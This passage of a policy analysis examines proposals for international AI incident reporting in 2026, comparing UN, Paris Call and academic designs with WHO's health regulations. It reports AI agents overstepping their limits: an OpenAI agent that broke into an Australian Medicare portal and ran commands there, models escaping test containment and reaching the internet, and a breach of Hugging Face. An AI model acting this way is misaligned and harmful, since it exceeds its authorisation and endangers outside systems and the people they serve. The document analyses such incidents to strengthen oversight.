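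Two days after the leaders' statement, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting as a ministerial briefing. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use to cause cyber, biological or chemical harm, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

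France's argument matters for incident reporting because the Council could order governments to notify one another of serious AI incidents without waiting for each to ratify a treaty, provided no permanent member vetoed the order. The Center on International Cooperation describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions at the meeting, so such an order is unlikely.

Many other members said the Council should not interfere with the work of UN agencies that already deal with AI, according to IPS Journal. The meeting relied heavily on the industry's view of the risks, since Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, was the only outside speaker who did not come from a technology company. Because the meeting was only a briefing, it did not oblige anyone to report incidents.

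The Center on International Cooperation also describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" from the same period. A channel between those two governments could be very useful in a crisis because their companies lead the field, but it would do little for an affected state like Australia unless one of them passed the warning on.

### The scientists' proposal for a registry

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published the most specific proposal so far. They want an international body to keep a registry of security incidents and set standards for containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. They also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee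 advanced AI*, a Reuters story.

Accounts of the letter differ on which incidents would go into the registry. CNA refers to "significant security incidents", while BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* says the body would receive reports of every security incident involving a containment failure.

The choice of rule could determine whether a warning arrives in time. Under the broad rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' access to the open internet in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It could have argued under the narrow rule that nothing significant had happened yet.

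The proposal covers only models capable of cyberattacks, so it would exclude a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice or a faulty program that cuts off a city's electricity. But this limit makes the registry easier to run, because relatively few organisations develop or test such models and a regulator could list them. The press accounts do not specify who would file the reports, although developers and testers are the obvious candidates.

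The scientists consider voluntary commitments inadequate, so they presumably want the duty to be legally binding. Governments would have to write it into national law, a treaty or both. The letter's signatories want every organisation that develops or tests cyber-capable models to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work on the rest.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of existential danger. The signatories partly agree about the cause. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, they describe some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger test environments could have prevented. LeCun's diagnosis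 is a reason to doubt the more alarming predictions, but it is not a good argument against a registry, since other industries' reporting systems mostly collect reports of engineering failures.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, recently suggested a similar body, a "technology stability board". BetaKit reports that it would regulate testing, evaluation and the release of models, and would include incident reporting. He has not said publicly who would report to it or whether they would have to.

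### Early warning in the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video, including heads of government, AI executives and the US Treasury Secretary. The Élysée published the resulting declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier models alone.

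The Paris Call goes further on incident reporting than the Finnish and Norwegian statement, mainly because companies signed it too. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), participants want common standards for assessing and communicating serious incidents. The signatories promise stronger early warning and notification, including for cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Until one exists, signatory companies have no single place to send their warnings.

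Governments also plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. These could matter as much as the promise to notify, because an employee might disclose an incident that the company chose not to report. But the channels would be national, so a foreign government would still depend on the government that received the tip to share it.

The declaration would have been of limited help in the first days after the breach. OpenAI is a signatory, and a public promise to give early warning might have made it come forward faster. But OpenAI could not have warned anyone about its own role before discovering it, which happened at most five days before the company disclosed it publicly.

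The Paris Call is not binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the content, but it would never work without regulators to follow up. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports his view more on the timing of disclosure than on whether disclosure happens at all.

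BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists ten companies among the first signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. Two weeks later, Macron said the total had reached 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

### Guterres's call in Barbados

On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN organised with Barbados in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as saying it should have "independent and credible oversight". This proposal is less specific than the agency he favoured in 2023.

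He later told reporters that the framework should provide a common foundation for safety. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists its six elements:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support to help every country put these into practice.

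Incident reporting is not on the list. Governments could include it under transparency when they negotiate the details, but they could just as easily limit transparency to information about how developers train and test a model. Independent evaluation would not replace incident reporting, because an evaluator would not automatically learn that a model had escaped months after testing.

WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres, in his speech to the summit, included "sharing lessons from serious incidents" among the ways the meeting could strengthen national approaches, along with common terminology and comparable assessments. The mention of incidents adds little to the "lessons learned" that governments can already share at the Global Dialogue.

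Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that the organisers did not intend the summit to produce a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help countries develop their own ways of assessing and managing risks. He also said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A fast warning is of little use to a government with no one to act on it, so an international body might have to offer technical help as well as information.

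Guterres's successor will have to pursue the framework. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four other initiatives that Guterres announced in July and that his successor will inherit. They concern child safety, capacity-building, funding and environmental transparency, and none is an incident registry.

### How the proposals compare

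| Proposal | International body | Incident reporting | Who would report | Binding duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | IAEA-style inspectorate for superintelligence | None | No one | No |
| Guterres, June 2023 | Agency inspired by the IAEA | None | No one | No |
| Experts' treaty letter, October 2023 | Compliance commission like the IAEA | None | No one | No, although the treaty's other rules would bind |
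| China's WAICO, July 2025 | New cooperation organisation | None evident | Unclear | Unclear |
| Finland, Norway and others, September 2026 | An institution for UN members to "explore" | Yes, but separate from the institution | Governments and regional organisations | No |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Body for containment standards | Yes, in a registry | Probably developers and testers | Intended, but needs new law |
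| Canada's AI minister, autumn 2026 | "Technology stability board" | Yes, without details | Unclear | Unclear |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A cooperation mechanism for signatories to study | Yes, as early warning and notification | Companies and governments | No |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Framework with independent oversight | Only the sharing of lessons | Unclear | No |

Companies have asked for less than the scientists. In August 2026, a month after the breach, OpenAI's open letter *collective cyberdefense* asked governments to strengthen their existing channels for sharing threat information and coordinating incident response. These channels are already available, but governments and companies built them mainly to deal with outside attackers, and a developer may not think to use them when its own model breaks into a system.

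### How governments have answered

No government has committed to sending incident reports to a new international agency. The United States sent its Treasury Secretary to Paris but did not sign, and has relied on a voluntary accord with six technology companies that has no formal means of enforcement. According to CNA, the Trump administration also blocked American developers until 11 October from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. It could presumably try to block incident reports from willing companies in the same way, so a promise from OpenAI or Anthropic is less secure than one from the United States.

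The European Union's position is not fully settled. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed the September statement, including its request to explore a new institution. But Henna Virkkunen, who leads the EU's technology policy, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The two positions can be compatible if the aim is to protect Europeans, since the Act lets European authorities demand reports from companies that sell in the EU, but it does not give Kenya or Barbados, for example, a right to see those reports.

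Britain did not sign the September statement at its launch, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the Paris meeting. He plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as Støre had hoped. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that they could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Neither position rules out a common reporting format. The G20 would bring the American and Chinese governments into the same discussion, but most small countries would be absent.

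Small countries have their own reasons to want incident reports. An interviewer asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should be able to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and spoke of making such protections a condition of sale. A government cannot claim compensation or cut off the right models unless it knows whose agent was responsible, and Hugging Face could not tell this in July.

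Macron proposed a similar measure in a video message to the summit. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he wants governments to make market access conditional on agreement to the Paris Call's principles. If a large group of importing countries did this and also required prompt notification of serious incidents, developers would have a commercial reason to report even without a treaty that included the United States. The EU is a large enough market to achieve this alone, though Barbados is not. The countries would still have to agree on where developers should send the reports.

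## How do academic designs for an international AI body handle incidents?

Politicians have not settled where developers should send incident reports, and academic designs for an international AI body only partly answer the question. Researchers have worked out how such a body could set standards, certify governments, track chips and inspect data centres. The most detailed reporting duties in these designs cover planned work and compliance with rules, so a developer could fulfil them without mentioning an accident.

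The designs also differ over how the body should use the information it receives. In some, the body would use it mainly to improve safety standards, while in others it would treat the information as evidence of a breach that could lead to inspections, lost trade or sanctions. A developer that expects its report to be used against it has a reason not to report an accident.

### Setting standards and helping countries meet them

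*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus, a "collaborative" would spread access to advanced AI, and a safety project would carry out research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Three years later, co-author Yoshua Bengio signed the scientists' letter calling for an incident registry.

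"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists eight functions for such institutions, and receiving incident reports is not one of them. Accidents are still a large part of the paper's case for international action. Ho and colleagues argue that national rules may fail to protect even the country that adopts them, because harm from accidents and misuse elsewhere can cross its borders.

The designs include reporting only as a way to monitor compliance. In the mildest version, governments would report how well they were meeting the standards, much as they report their progress under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter organisation would check whether governments had adopted good rules and enforced them. The most intrusive version would send inspectors to large data centres. In any of these versions, the organisation might never learn that a model had escaped during a test, even if every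 compliance report was accurate.

The paper discusses how the organisation would struggle to keep its standards current, because international standard-setting is slow and AI changes quickly. Reports of actual failures would help by showing which standards to revise first. The paper also has two ideas that come close to incident reporting. The collaborative could use its own AI to identify failures in deployed systems, including some that developers had missed or hidden, and the safety project could study how to respond to accidents. But no institution is responsible for passing such findings to the governments at risk.

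*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency whose main tasks would be to develop safeguard standards, monitor and inspect frontier AI, and promote research and shared benefits. Governments could eventually let the agency's auditors into data centres to test whether facilities and processes met the standards. Incident reporting is not among these tasks, although an agency with auditors and technical staff would be well placed to handle it.

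Audits and independent evaluations would still miss some problems that incident reports could reveal. Wei and Heim note that some capabilities may appear only after release, and that general-purpose models can cause harm in many settings, most of which an auditor would never see.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommends an international organisation that would start as a forum for policy debate and gain regulatory power as support grew, because states would at first be reluctant to give up authority. Incident reporting would suit the early stage, since exchanging lessons requires little authority. But governments would want to know whether reports they shared with the forum could be used against them once it became a regulator.

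### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each country's regulator would apply them to domestic companies. The organization would then check whether the country met them.

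Participating states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make such bans a condition of certification, so a government that stopped enforcing the system would risk losing its own certificate.

Trager and colleagues contrast this with an IAEA-style agency. In their design, domestic regulators would deal directly with companies, which would make it easier to protect frontier developers' secrets and to respond quickly when a company broke the rules. In a table comparing several institutional models, the paper credits the IAEA with standards, monitoring and tracking key resources, but not with gathering information. That category probably refers to scientific evidence, since the paper credits the climate panel and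 the physics laboratory CERN with it. A reader who chose a model from the table would miss the IAEA's incident reporting systems, which are its most relevant feature for AI accidents.

In this design, the domestic regulator would usually be the first authority to learn of an incident. If a model from a certified country broke into a hospital network abroad, the regulator could tell the international organisation, which could warn other hospitals. But the organisation might also conclude that the regulator had failed to supervise the developer. If the country lost its certificate, all its AI companies could lose export markets, even those that had done nothing wrong. The regulator would therefore be under strong pressure at home to settle the matter privately.

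A similar problem arose in public health in November 2021, when South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The WHO had not ordered these restrictions and advised against them, but South Africa still suffered for reporting promptly. Likewise, an AI organisation could promise not to punish a country for reporting an incident, but importing countries could still punish it themselves.

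The organisation could use certification to reward openness by judging countries on how they handled incidents rather than how many they reported. A country that reported 30 incidents in a year and could show what it had fixed might deserve its certificate more than one with a similar AI industry that reported none. The organisation could also require a working national reporting system before issuing a certificate. The trade penalty would then fall on countries that hid accidents or had no way to find them.

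Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Its staff would then see incidents more directly, and governments would have less opportunity to withhold reports. But most frontier developers are in countries that could do their own monitoring, so the service would be less likely to uncover the most important incidents.

### A ban on superintelligence, backed by inspections

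The most detailed reporting duties are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would ban large training runs, restrict some AI research and move most AI chips into monitored facilities.

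The limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government would have to report it in advance to a Coalition Technical Body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² would need no approval.

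| What someone would report | Who would report it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| A planned training run above 10²² operations | The government responsible for the developer | Approval, required changes or refusal |
| An unreported or illegal run | The government that discovered it | A halt until the Technical Body allows it to resume |
| An accidental discovery in a restricted area of research | Researchers, through a national agency | Containment of the discovery; the same agency can impose penalties |
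| Evidence of a violation | Governments and whistleblowers | A request for an explanation, an inspection or sanctions |

A serious accident with an existing chatbot or agent would not by itself trigger any of these reports, because none of them depends on harm. This fits the draft's purpose, since Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. But governments that joined the treaty could still have no agreed way to learn about many serious AI accidents.

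Monitored training runs are a partial exception. If the Technical Body noticed worrying capabilities or behaviour during one, it could pause that run or a whole class of similar runs without waiting for a developer to report the problem. This would help with failures during training, but a rule limited to training might have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing models.

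A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then require more monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage or attack facilities being used to develop superintelligence. The Council would act by consensus, so either founding member could block a finding against itself. Other countries would lack this protection, so they would have more reason to worry about what they report.

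### An accident that looks like a violation

The draft's numbers can illustrate how an honest mistake would be treated. The coalition would leave groups of chips unmonitored up to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations.

Suppose a university uses one for a six-day training run, which needs no approval. A software fault keeps the run going over a holiday weekend. By the time someone notices, it has lasted nine days, used about 1.2 × 10²² operations and crossed the limit. The model is small and harmless, but a report would be useful because the fault may affect other laboratories that use the same software.

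The draft makes that report risky. Article IV would require the government to report the run once it knew about it. Under Article II, the coalition would assume that unauthorised development beyond the limits was meant to create superintelligence. The Council would probably accept the university's explanation in such a minor case, but the draft does not guarantee this. Nobody is monitoring the cluster, so the university could delete the model and hope no one finds out.

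Article IX creates a similar problem for researchers who accidentally discover a restricted method, such as a much cheaper way to train powerful models. Each country would set up a secure channel for reporting such discoveries. The agency running the channel would also penalise people for restricted research, and the article does not exempt those who come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest the US Department of Energy's system for reporting safety and security occurrences as a possible template, but copying its forms and secure storage would not reassure a researcher who feared prosecution.

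The Technical Body would also have to pass all the information it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Neither of these two leading powers is likely to trust a shared body completely, and this would let them check each other. A third country that reported an accident could therefore reveal a weakness in its AI systems to both governments.

### What papers from 2026 add

Several papers from 2026 examine the assumptions behind these designs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that IAEA inspectors can measure. It adds that the states of most concern can refuse the IAEA's most intrusive inspections because the agreement that permits them is voluntary. An AI agency with the same weaknesses would lose some of its best evidence if it discouraged developers and employees from reporting.

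*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several international proposals, including those by Belfield and by Ho and colleagues, and finds that they depend on technical monitoring tools that are not ready for use in regulation. These include chips that record their own use and cryptographic proof that a developer has followed training rules. A shared incident form does not require these tools, so governments could start collecting reports while engineers develop them.

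*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for an international AI agency that the United Nations would convene, with talks between the United States and China aimed at establishing it by 2028. The paper also explains that the IAEA can begin a special inspection when it considers its information insufficient. An AI agency that copied this rule would need to exempt early incident notices. Otherwise, developers would delay reporting until they had a full account, because gaps in a first notice could bring inspectors.

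*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the IAEA's combination of inspections and technical assistance, and on the WHO's International Health Regulations, which set binding rules for reporting epidemics and tracing their source across borders. Source tracing could have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. The health model also lets a country report an outbreak without admitting that it broke a rule, which is a further advantage for AI.

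### How the designs compare

| Design | Main mechanism | Where incident information would fit | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | International standards, help for governments and possible monitoring | Reviews of standards and safety research | Mainly learning |
| Belfield | An agency that sets standards, inspects and shares benefits | A supplement to audits and tests | Learning, or checking compliance |
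| Trager and colleagues | Certification of countries, backed by trade restrictions | Reports from domestic regulators | Evidence of how well a country regulates |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research, backed by inspections and sanctions | Monitoring, reports of accidental discoveries and whistleblowing | Mainly enforcement |

The third column is partly inferred from how each body would work, because not all the designs provide for incident reports. The difference in the last column is also one of degree, since a standard-setting organisation could start penalising countries after a serious accident, and an enforcement body could use what it learned to improve its rules. Developers would judge either body by what had happened to those who reported before them.

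### Why enforcement discourages reports

A simple calculation shows how much the likely response matters. Let *R* be the cost a developer expects if it reports an incident. Let *D* be the cost if it stays silent and someone finds out, and let *p* be the probability that someone does. A developer that cares only about these costs will report when:

*R < p × D*

Suppose getting caught hiding an incident would cost $100 million. If a report costs $10 million in repairs and staff time, reporting is cheaper when the chance of discovery is above 10%. Now suppose a report also brings an inspection and a halt to training, which cost another $50 million. Reporting would then be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 60%. Doubling the penalty for concealment to $200 million would lower that threshold to 30%, still three times the original 10%.

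Near misses are the most likely to go unreported in this way. A power cut has witnesses, so *p* is high, but if a model reaches the open internet for an hour and does no damage, only a few employees may know.

The calculation leaves out some good reasons to report. Companies may want to protect the public, keep their customers' trust or help others defend themselves. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach even though no treaty required it to. But a reporting system should also work for less willing developers and for incidents that are easier to hide.

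A report may also reach the international body only if the developer decides to tell its government and the government then decides to tell the body. If each were 70% likely to pass the information on, the body would learn of only 49% of incidents. Penalties on the country, such as the loss of a certificate, would make the government more reluctant to report, even if the developer had told it everything.

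### How the authors deal with the conflict

Ho and colleagues write that more intrusive monitoring would make agreement harder to reach, and that states may fear losing secrets to inspectors. Both are reasons a government might refuse to join. The paper does not consider whether a government that had joined would become less candid about accidents.

Its proposed incentives, which might include access to advanced AI or computing power, could discourage or encourage incident reporting. A country would have more to lose by reporting if it kept this access only while its safety record looked clean, but it would have a reason to be open if it kept the access by reporting promptly and fixing problems.

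Scher and colleagues' design relies less on voluntary honesty. It would use intelligence agencies, on-site inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to increase the chance of discovering a violation. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and confidentiality contracts would not prevent them from reporting. Governments would have to protect them from retaliation and would offer them asylum.

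These protections work well against deliberate concealment, because a secret project needs staff and some of them may object to it. They are less useful for accidents. An engineer may not realise that a strange test result matters. The protections also cover disclosures about treaty violations or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and a worrying but limited near miss might be neither. They protect only the individual who speaks up, so the company and the country would still face the consequences.

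The draft's timetable is another partial answer. Before any limits on training took effect, the United States and China would set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems each year. Reporting would be less risky at that stage because there would be few rules to break. But both governments would know that binding limits were supposed to follow, so without a promise that no one would later use the early disclosures as evidence, they would have reason to leave out anything embarrassing.

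A better rule would penalize developers for hiding or lying about an accident, but not for the accident itself if they reported it promptly and truthfully. In the calculation above, this lowers *R* and keeps *D* high. In the draft treaty, the university with the runaway training job could then report it without being presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would seriously object to a broad exemption, because they believe that no one can be allowed to create superintelligence even once, and a developer could disguise a deliberate violation as an accident. The exemption could therefore cover only small overruns that the developer reported within days, with its logs, and could exclude repeat cases. It would also have to let the authorities stop a continuing danger. If a model were still loose, they could order a shutdown even though the developer had come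 forward.

The IAEA can keep accident reports apart from its safeguards inspections because an accident at a power plant usually reveals little about whether a country is secretly making weapons. This separation is harder for AI. A report that a model broke out of a secure test environment is a safety lesson for other developers, but it may also show that the model has capabilities the treaty was meant to prevent.

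The international body could hardly ignore a developer's incident report, but it could respond without singling out that developer. The draft treaty lets the head of the Technical Body tighten training limits for all developers for 30 days when waiting would create a security risk. Because competitors would face the same limits, the developer that reported the incident would lose less ground to those that had kept quiet.

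## What would have to be reported, by whom, and which states must join?

Protecting developers that report promptly does little good without a rule on what to report, how soon and to whom. Public health has the most developed rule of this kind. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks within days, and WHO can question a government that has not reported one. An AI body could copy much of this, but it would first need a legal basis.

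### Three legal bases for the mandate

Governments could add incident reporting to the Global Dialogue's tasks, open a voluntary registry or negotiate a treaty.

| Legal basis | What it can oblige | What it cannot oblige | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to the Dialogue's tasks | A UN office to receive reports and pass them on | Any state or developer to send one | About a year, since the Assembly took 11 months to turn the Global Digital Compact into a resolution on the Dialogue |
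| Voluntary registry | Only what participants promise one another | Anyone who stays out or leaves | Months, if an existing organisation hosts it |
| Treaty | Member states to notify, and to pass laws that make developers report | States that do not join | Between six months and 12 years, on past experience |

Treaties vary so widely in how long they take because of differences in the shock that prompts them and in how much they cover. The nuclear notification convention came into force six months after Chernobyl. WHO's members asked for a revision of their health regulations in 1995, but didn't adopt it until 2005, and it took effect in 2007. The health rules also require countries to build laboratories and surveillance systems, which gave governments much more to argue about. An AI treaty could take effect quickly if it covered only notification, but probably not if it also covered inspections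 or limits on training.

In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update reports that he wants to begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. A framework convention usually sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, so a duty to report incidents could be years away unless governments include it in the convention itself.

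A voluntary registry could open while diplomats negotiated a treaty. If its founders drafted the reporting trigger and deadlines like legal requirements, diplomats could later make them compulsory by treaty without starting again.

### How governments report outbreaks to WHO

The health regulations legally bind 196 countries, as the European Commission (2024) explains in a proposal on their latest amendments. WHO's members adopted them under Article 21 of its constitution, which lets the organisation's assembly make rules that bind every member except those that opt out, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that join it.

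Each country must name a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When a report of an urgent event arrives from a hospital or a laboratory, the country has 48 hours to assess it, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. Officials do this with a decision instrument that has four questions, which WHO's *Reporting events* lists:

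1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and new subtypes of human influenza, always require notification. Cholera, yellow fever and some others require it only if they could spread across a border.

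The two deadlines allow 72 hours in total, and politics can still influence reporting in that time. The UK government's protocol for its focal point requires the health ministry to approve a notification within the same 24 hours, before it goes to WHO.

WHO can use media reports, information from other countries and other informal sources without waiting for a government to come forward. It must ask the country concerned to verify any unreported event that could become an international emergency. The country then has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and share what it knows, according to a presentation by WHO (2023). PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that in an average month staff scan 60,000 pieces of information, find 1,000 relevant signals and identify about 35 new events.

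### How well governments comply

The reporting record in two of the worst recent outbreaks is poor. The encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations* describes a review of seven major reports on the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic. The reports named inadequate compliance with the regulations as a major cause of the slow response and agreed that countries could not be relied on to assess their own readiness. Much of the poor compliance came from a lack of capacity, since a government cannot report an outbreak that its clinics have not recognised.

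The second case concerns the duty to answer. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement by health authorities in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. The right to use unofficial sources let WHO ask questions before it had a formal report, but China answered about a day after the deadline. Both cases are famous failures, so they are weak evidence of how often governments notify WHO on time in ordinary months.

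The notification deadline runs from the end of the assessment, so a slow assessment delays notification. Several governments have tried to change this. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed that Article 6, the main notification rule, give states 48 hours from when the focal point received the information, according to a compilation of proposed amendments published by WHO (2023). Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar. The amended Article 6, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), still counts 24 hours from the assessment.

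The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after WHO's members adopted them. They took effect this quickly because they bound every state that did not opt out. A letter from WHO (2024) gave states ten months to reject the changes, which would otherwise bind them after twelve. The amendments require each country to set up a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025) explains how. They also create a committee to help states comply, but it cannot punish them.

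The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. It is less clear whether leaving also ended its duties under the earlier version of the regulations, because a country can be a party to them without belonging to WHO. An opt-out clause would suit AI, since governments will need to revise a reporting rule as the technology changes. But it can also leave countries under different versions of the rule, and it cannot stop a state from leaving.

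### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

An incident in Australia is a good test of whether the health questions would work for AI. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by a minister in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

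The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or credentials.

The health questions need only modest changes to apply to AI.

| AI version of the question | Answer for the Medicare portal |
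|---|---|
| Is the harm to people, essential services, rights or property serious? | No |
| Did the system do something unusual or unexpected? | Yes |
| Could the same model, method or fault affect systems in other countries? | Yes |
| Is a government likely to restrict the model or the developer's services? | Doubtful |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the agent had seen only aggregate statistics and internal files. The breach bears on which states must join because an American company's agent entered an Australian server. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations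 worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

The fourth question is speculative but not far-fetched. In June 2026, after a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on two Anthropic models, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. After the Medicare breach, Australia planned new rules but did not cut off OpenAI's services.

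Two answers are clearly yes, so the event would require notification. That is the right result, because the unusual method was a useful warning even though the harm was small. Other triggers would have missed it. The event would fail the Advisory Body's test because the breach did not overwhelm Australia's agencies. A duty to report crimes would not have applied either, because the agent broke no Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

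The adapted questions, by contrast, would make too many incidents reportable. Almost any new misbehaviour by an agent with internet access is unexpected and could happen in another country, so it would get two yes answers. Even a chatbot giving a new kind of wrong answer would qualify. The questions should therefore apply only if the system has caused harm, entered something without permission or escaped its developer's control.

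An AI reporting scheme could also list incidents that always require notification, as the International Health Regulations do for diseases such as smallpox. The list could include the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model running where its developer cannot stop it, and unauthorised entry to a hospital, utility or government system. The Medicare breach would be on that list, so nobody would need to spend 48 hours assessing whether to report it.

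The trigger should also describe what a system did, however the developer classifies the event. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and discussed it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because the breach affected outsiders' security. A rule that covered only "security incidents" would have let the company classify the earlier signs as research.

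### The actual dates against the deadlines

The agent entered the portal on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after the internal record.

The health regulations put the duty to notify on the state where an event occurs. An AI rule copied from them would have made Australia responsible for reporting a breach it knew nothing about. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The first duty to notify should therefore fall on the developer and its host state,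 here OpenAI and the United States.

Suppose a developer has 24 hours after learning of an incident to tell its government and the owner of the affected system. The government then has 48 hours to assess the incident and another 24 to report it, as under the health rules. The table counts from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of the incident.

| Step | Deadline under the adapted rule | What happened |
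|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells the portal's owner and the US focal point | 13 August | It emailed the owner on 10 September |
| The US government finishes its assessment | 15 August | No rule required one |
| The US government notifies Australia and the international body | 16 August | No rule required it, and no such body existed |
| Australia finishes its own assessment | 13 September, counting from when staff read the email | Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September |
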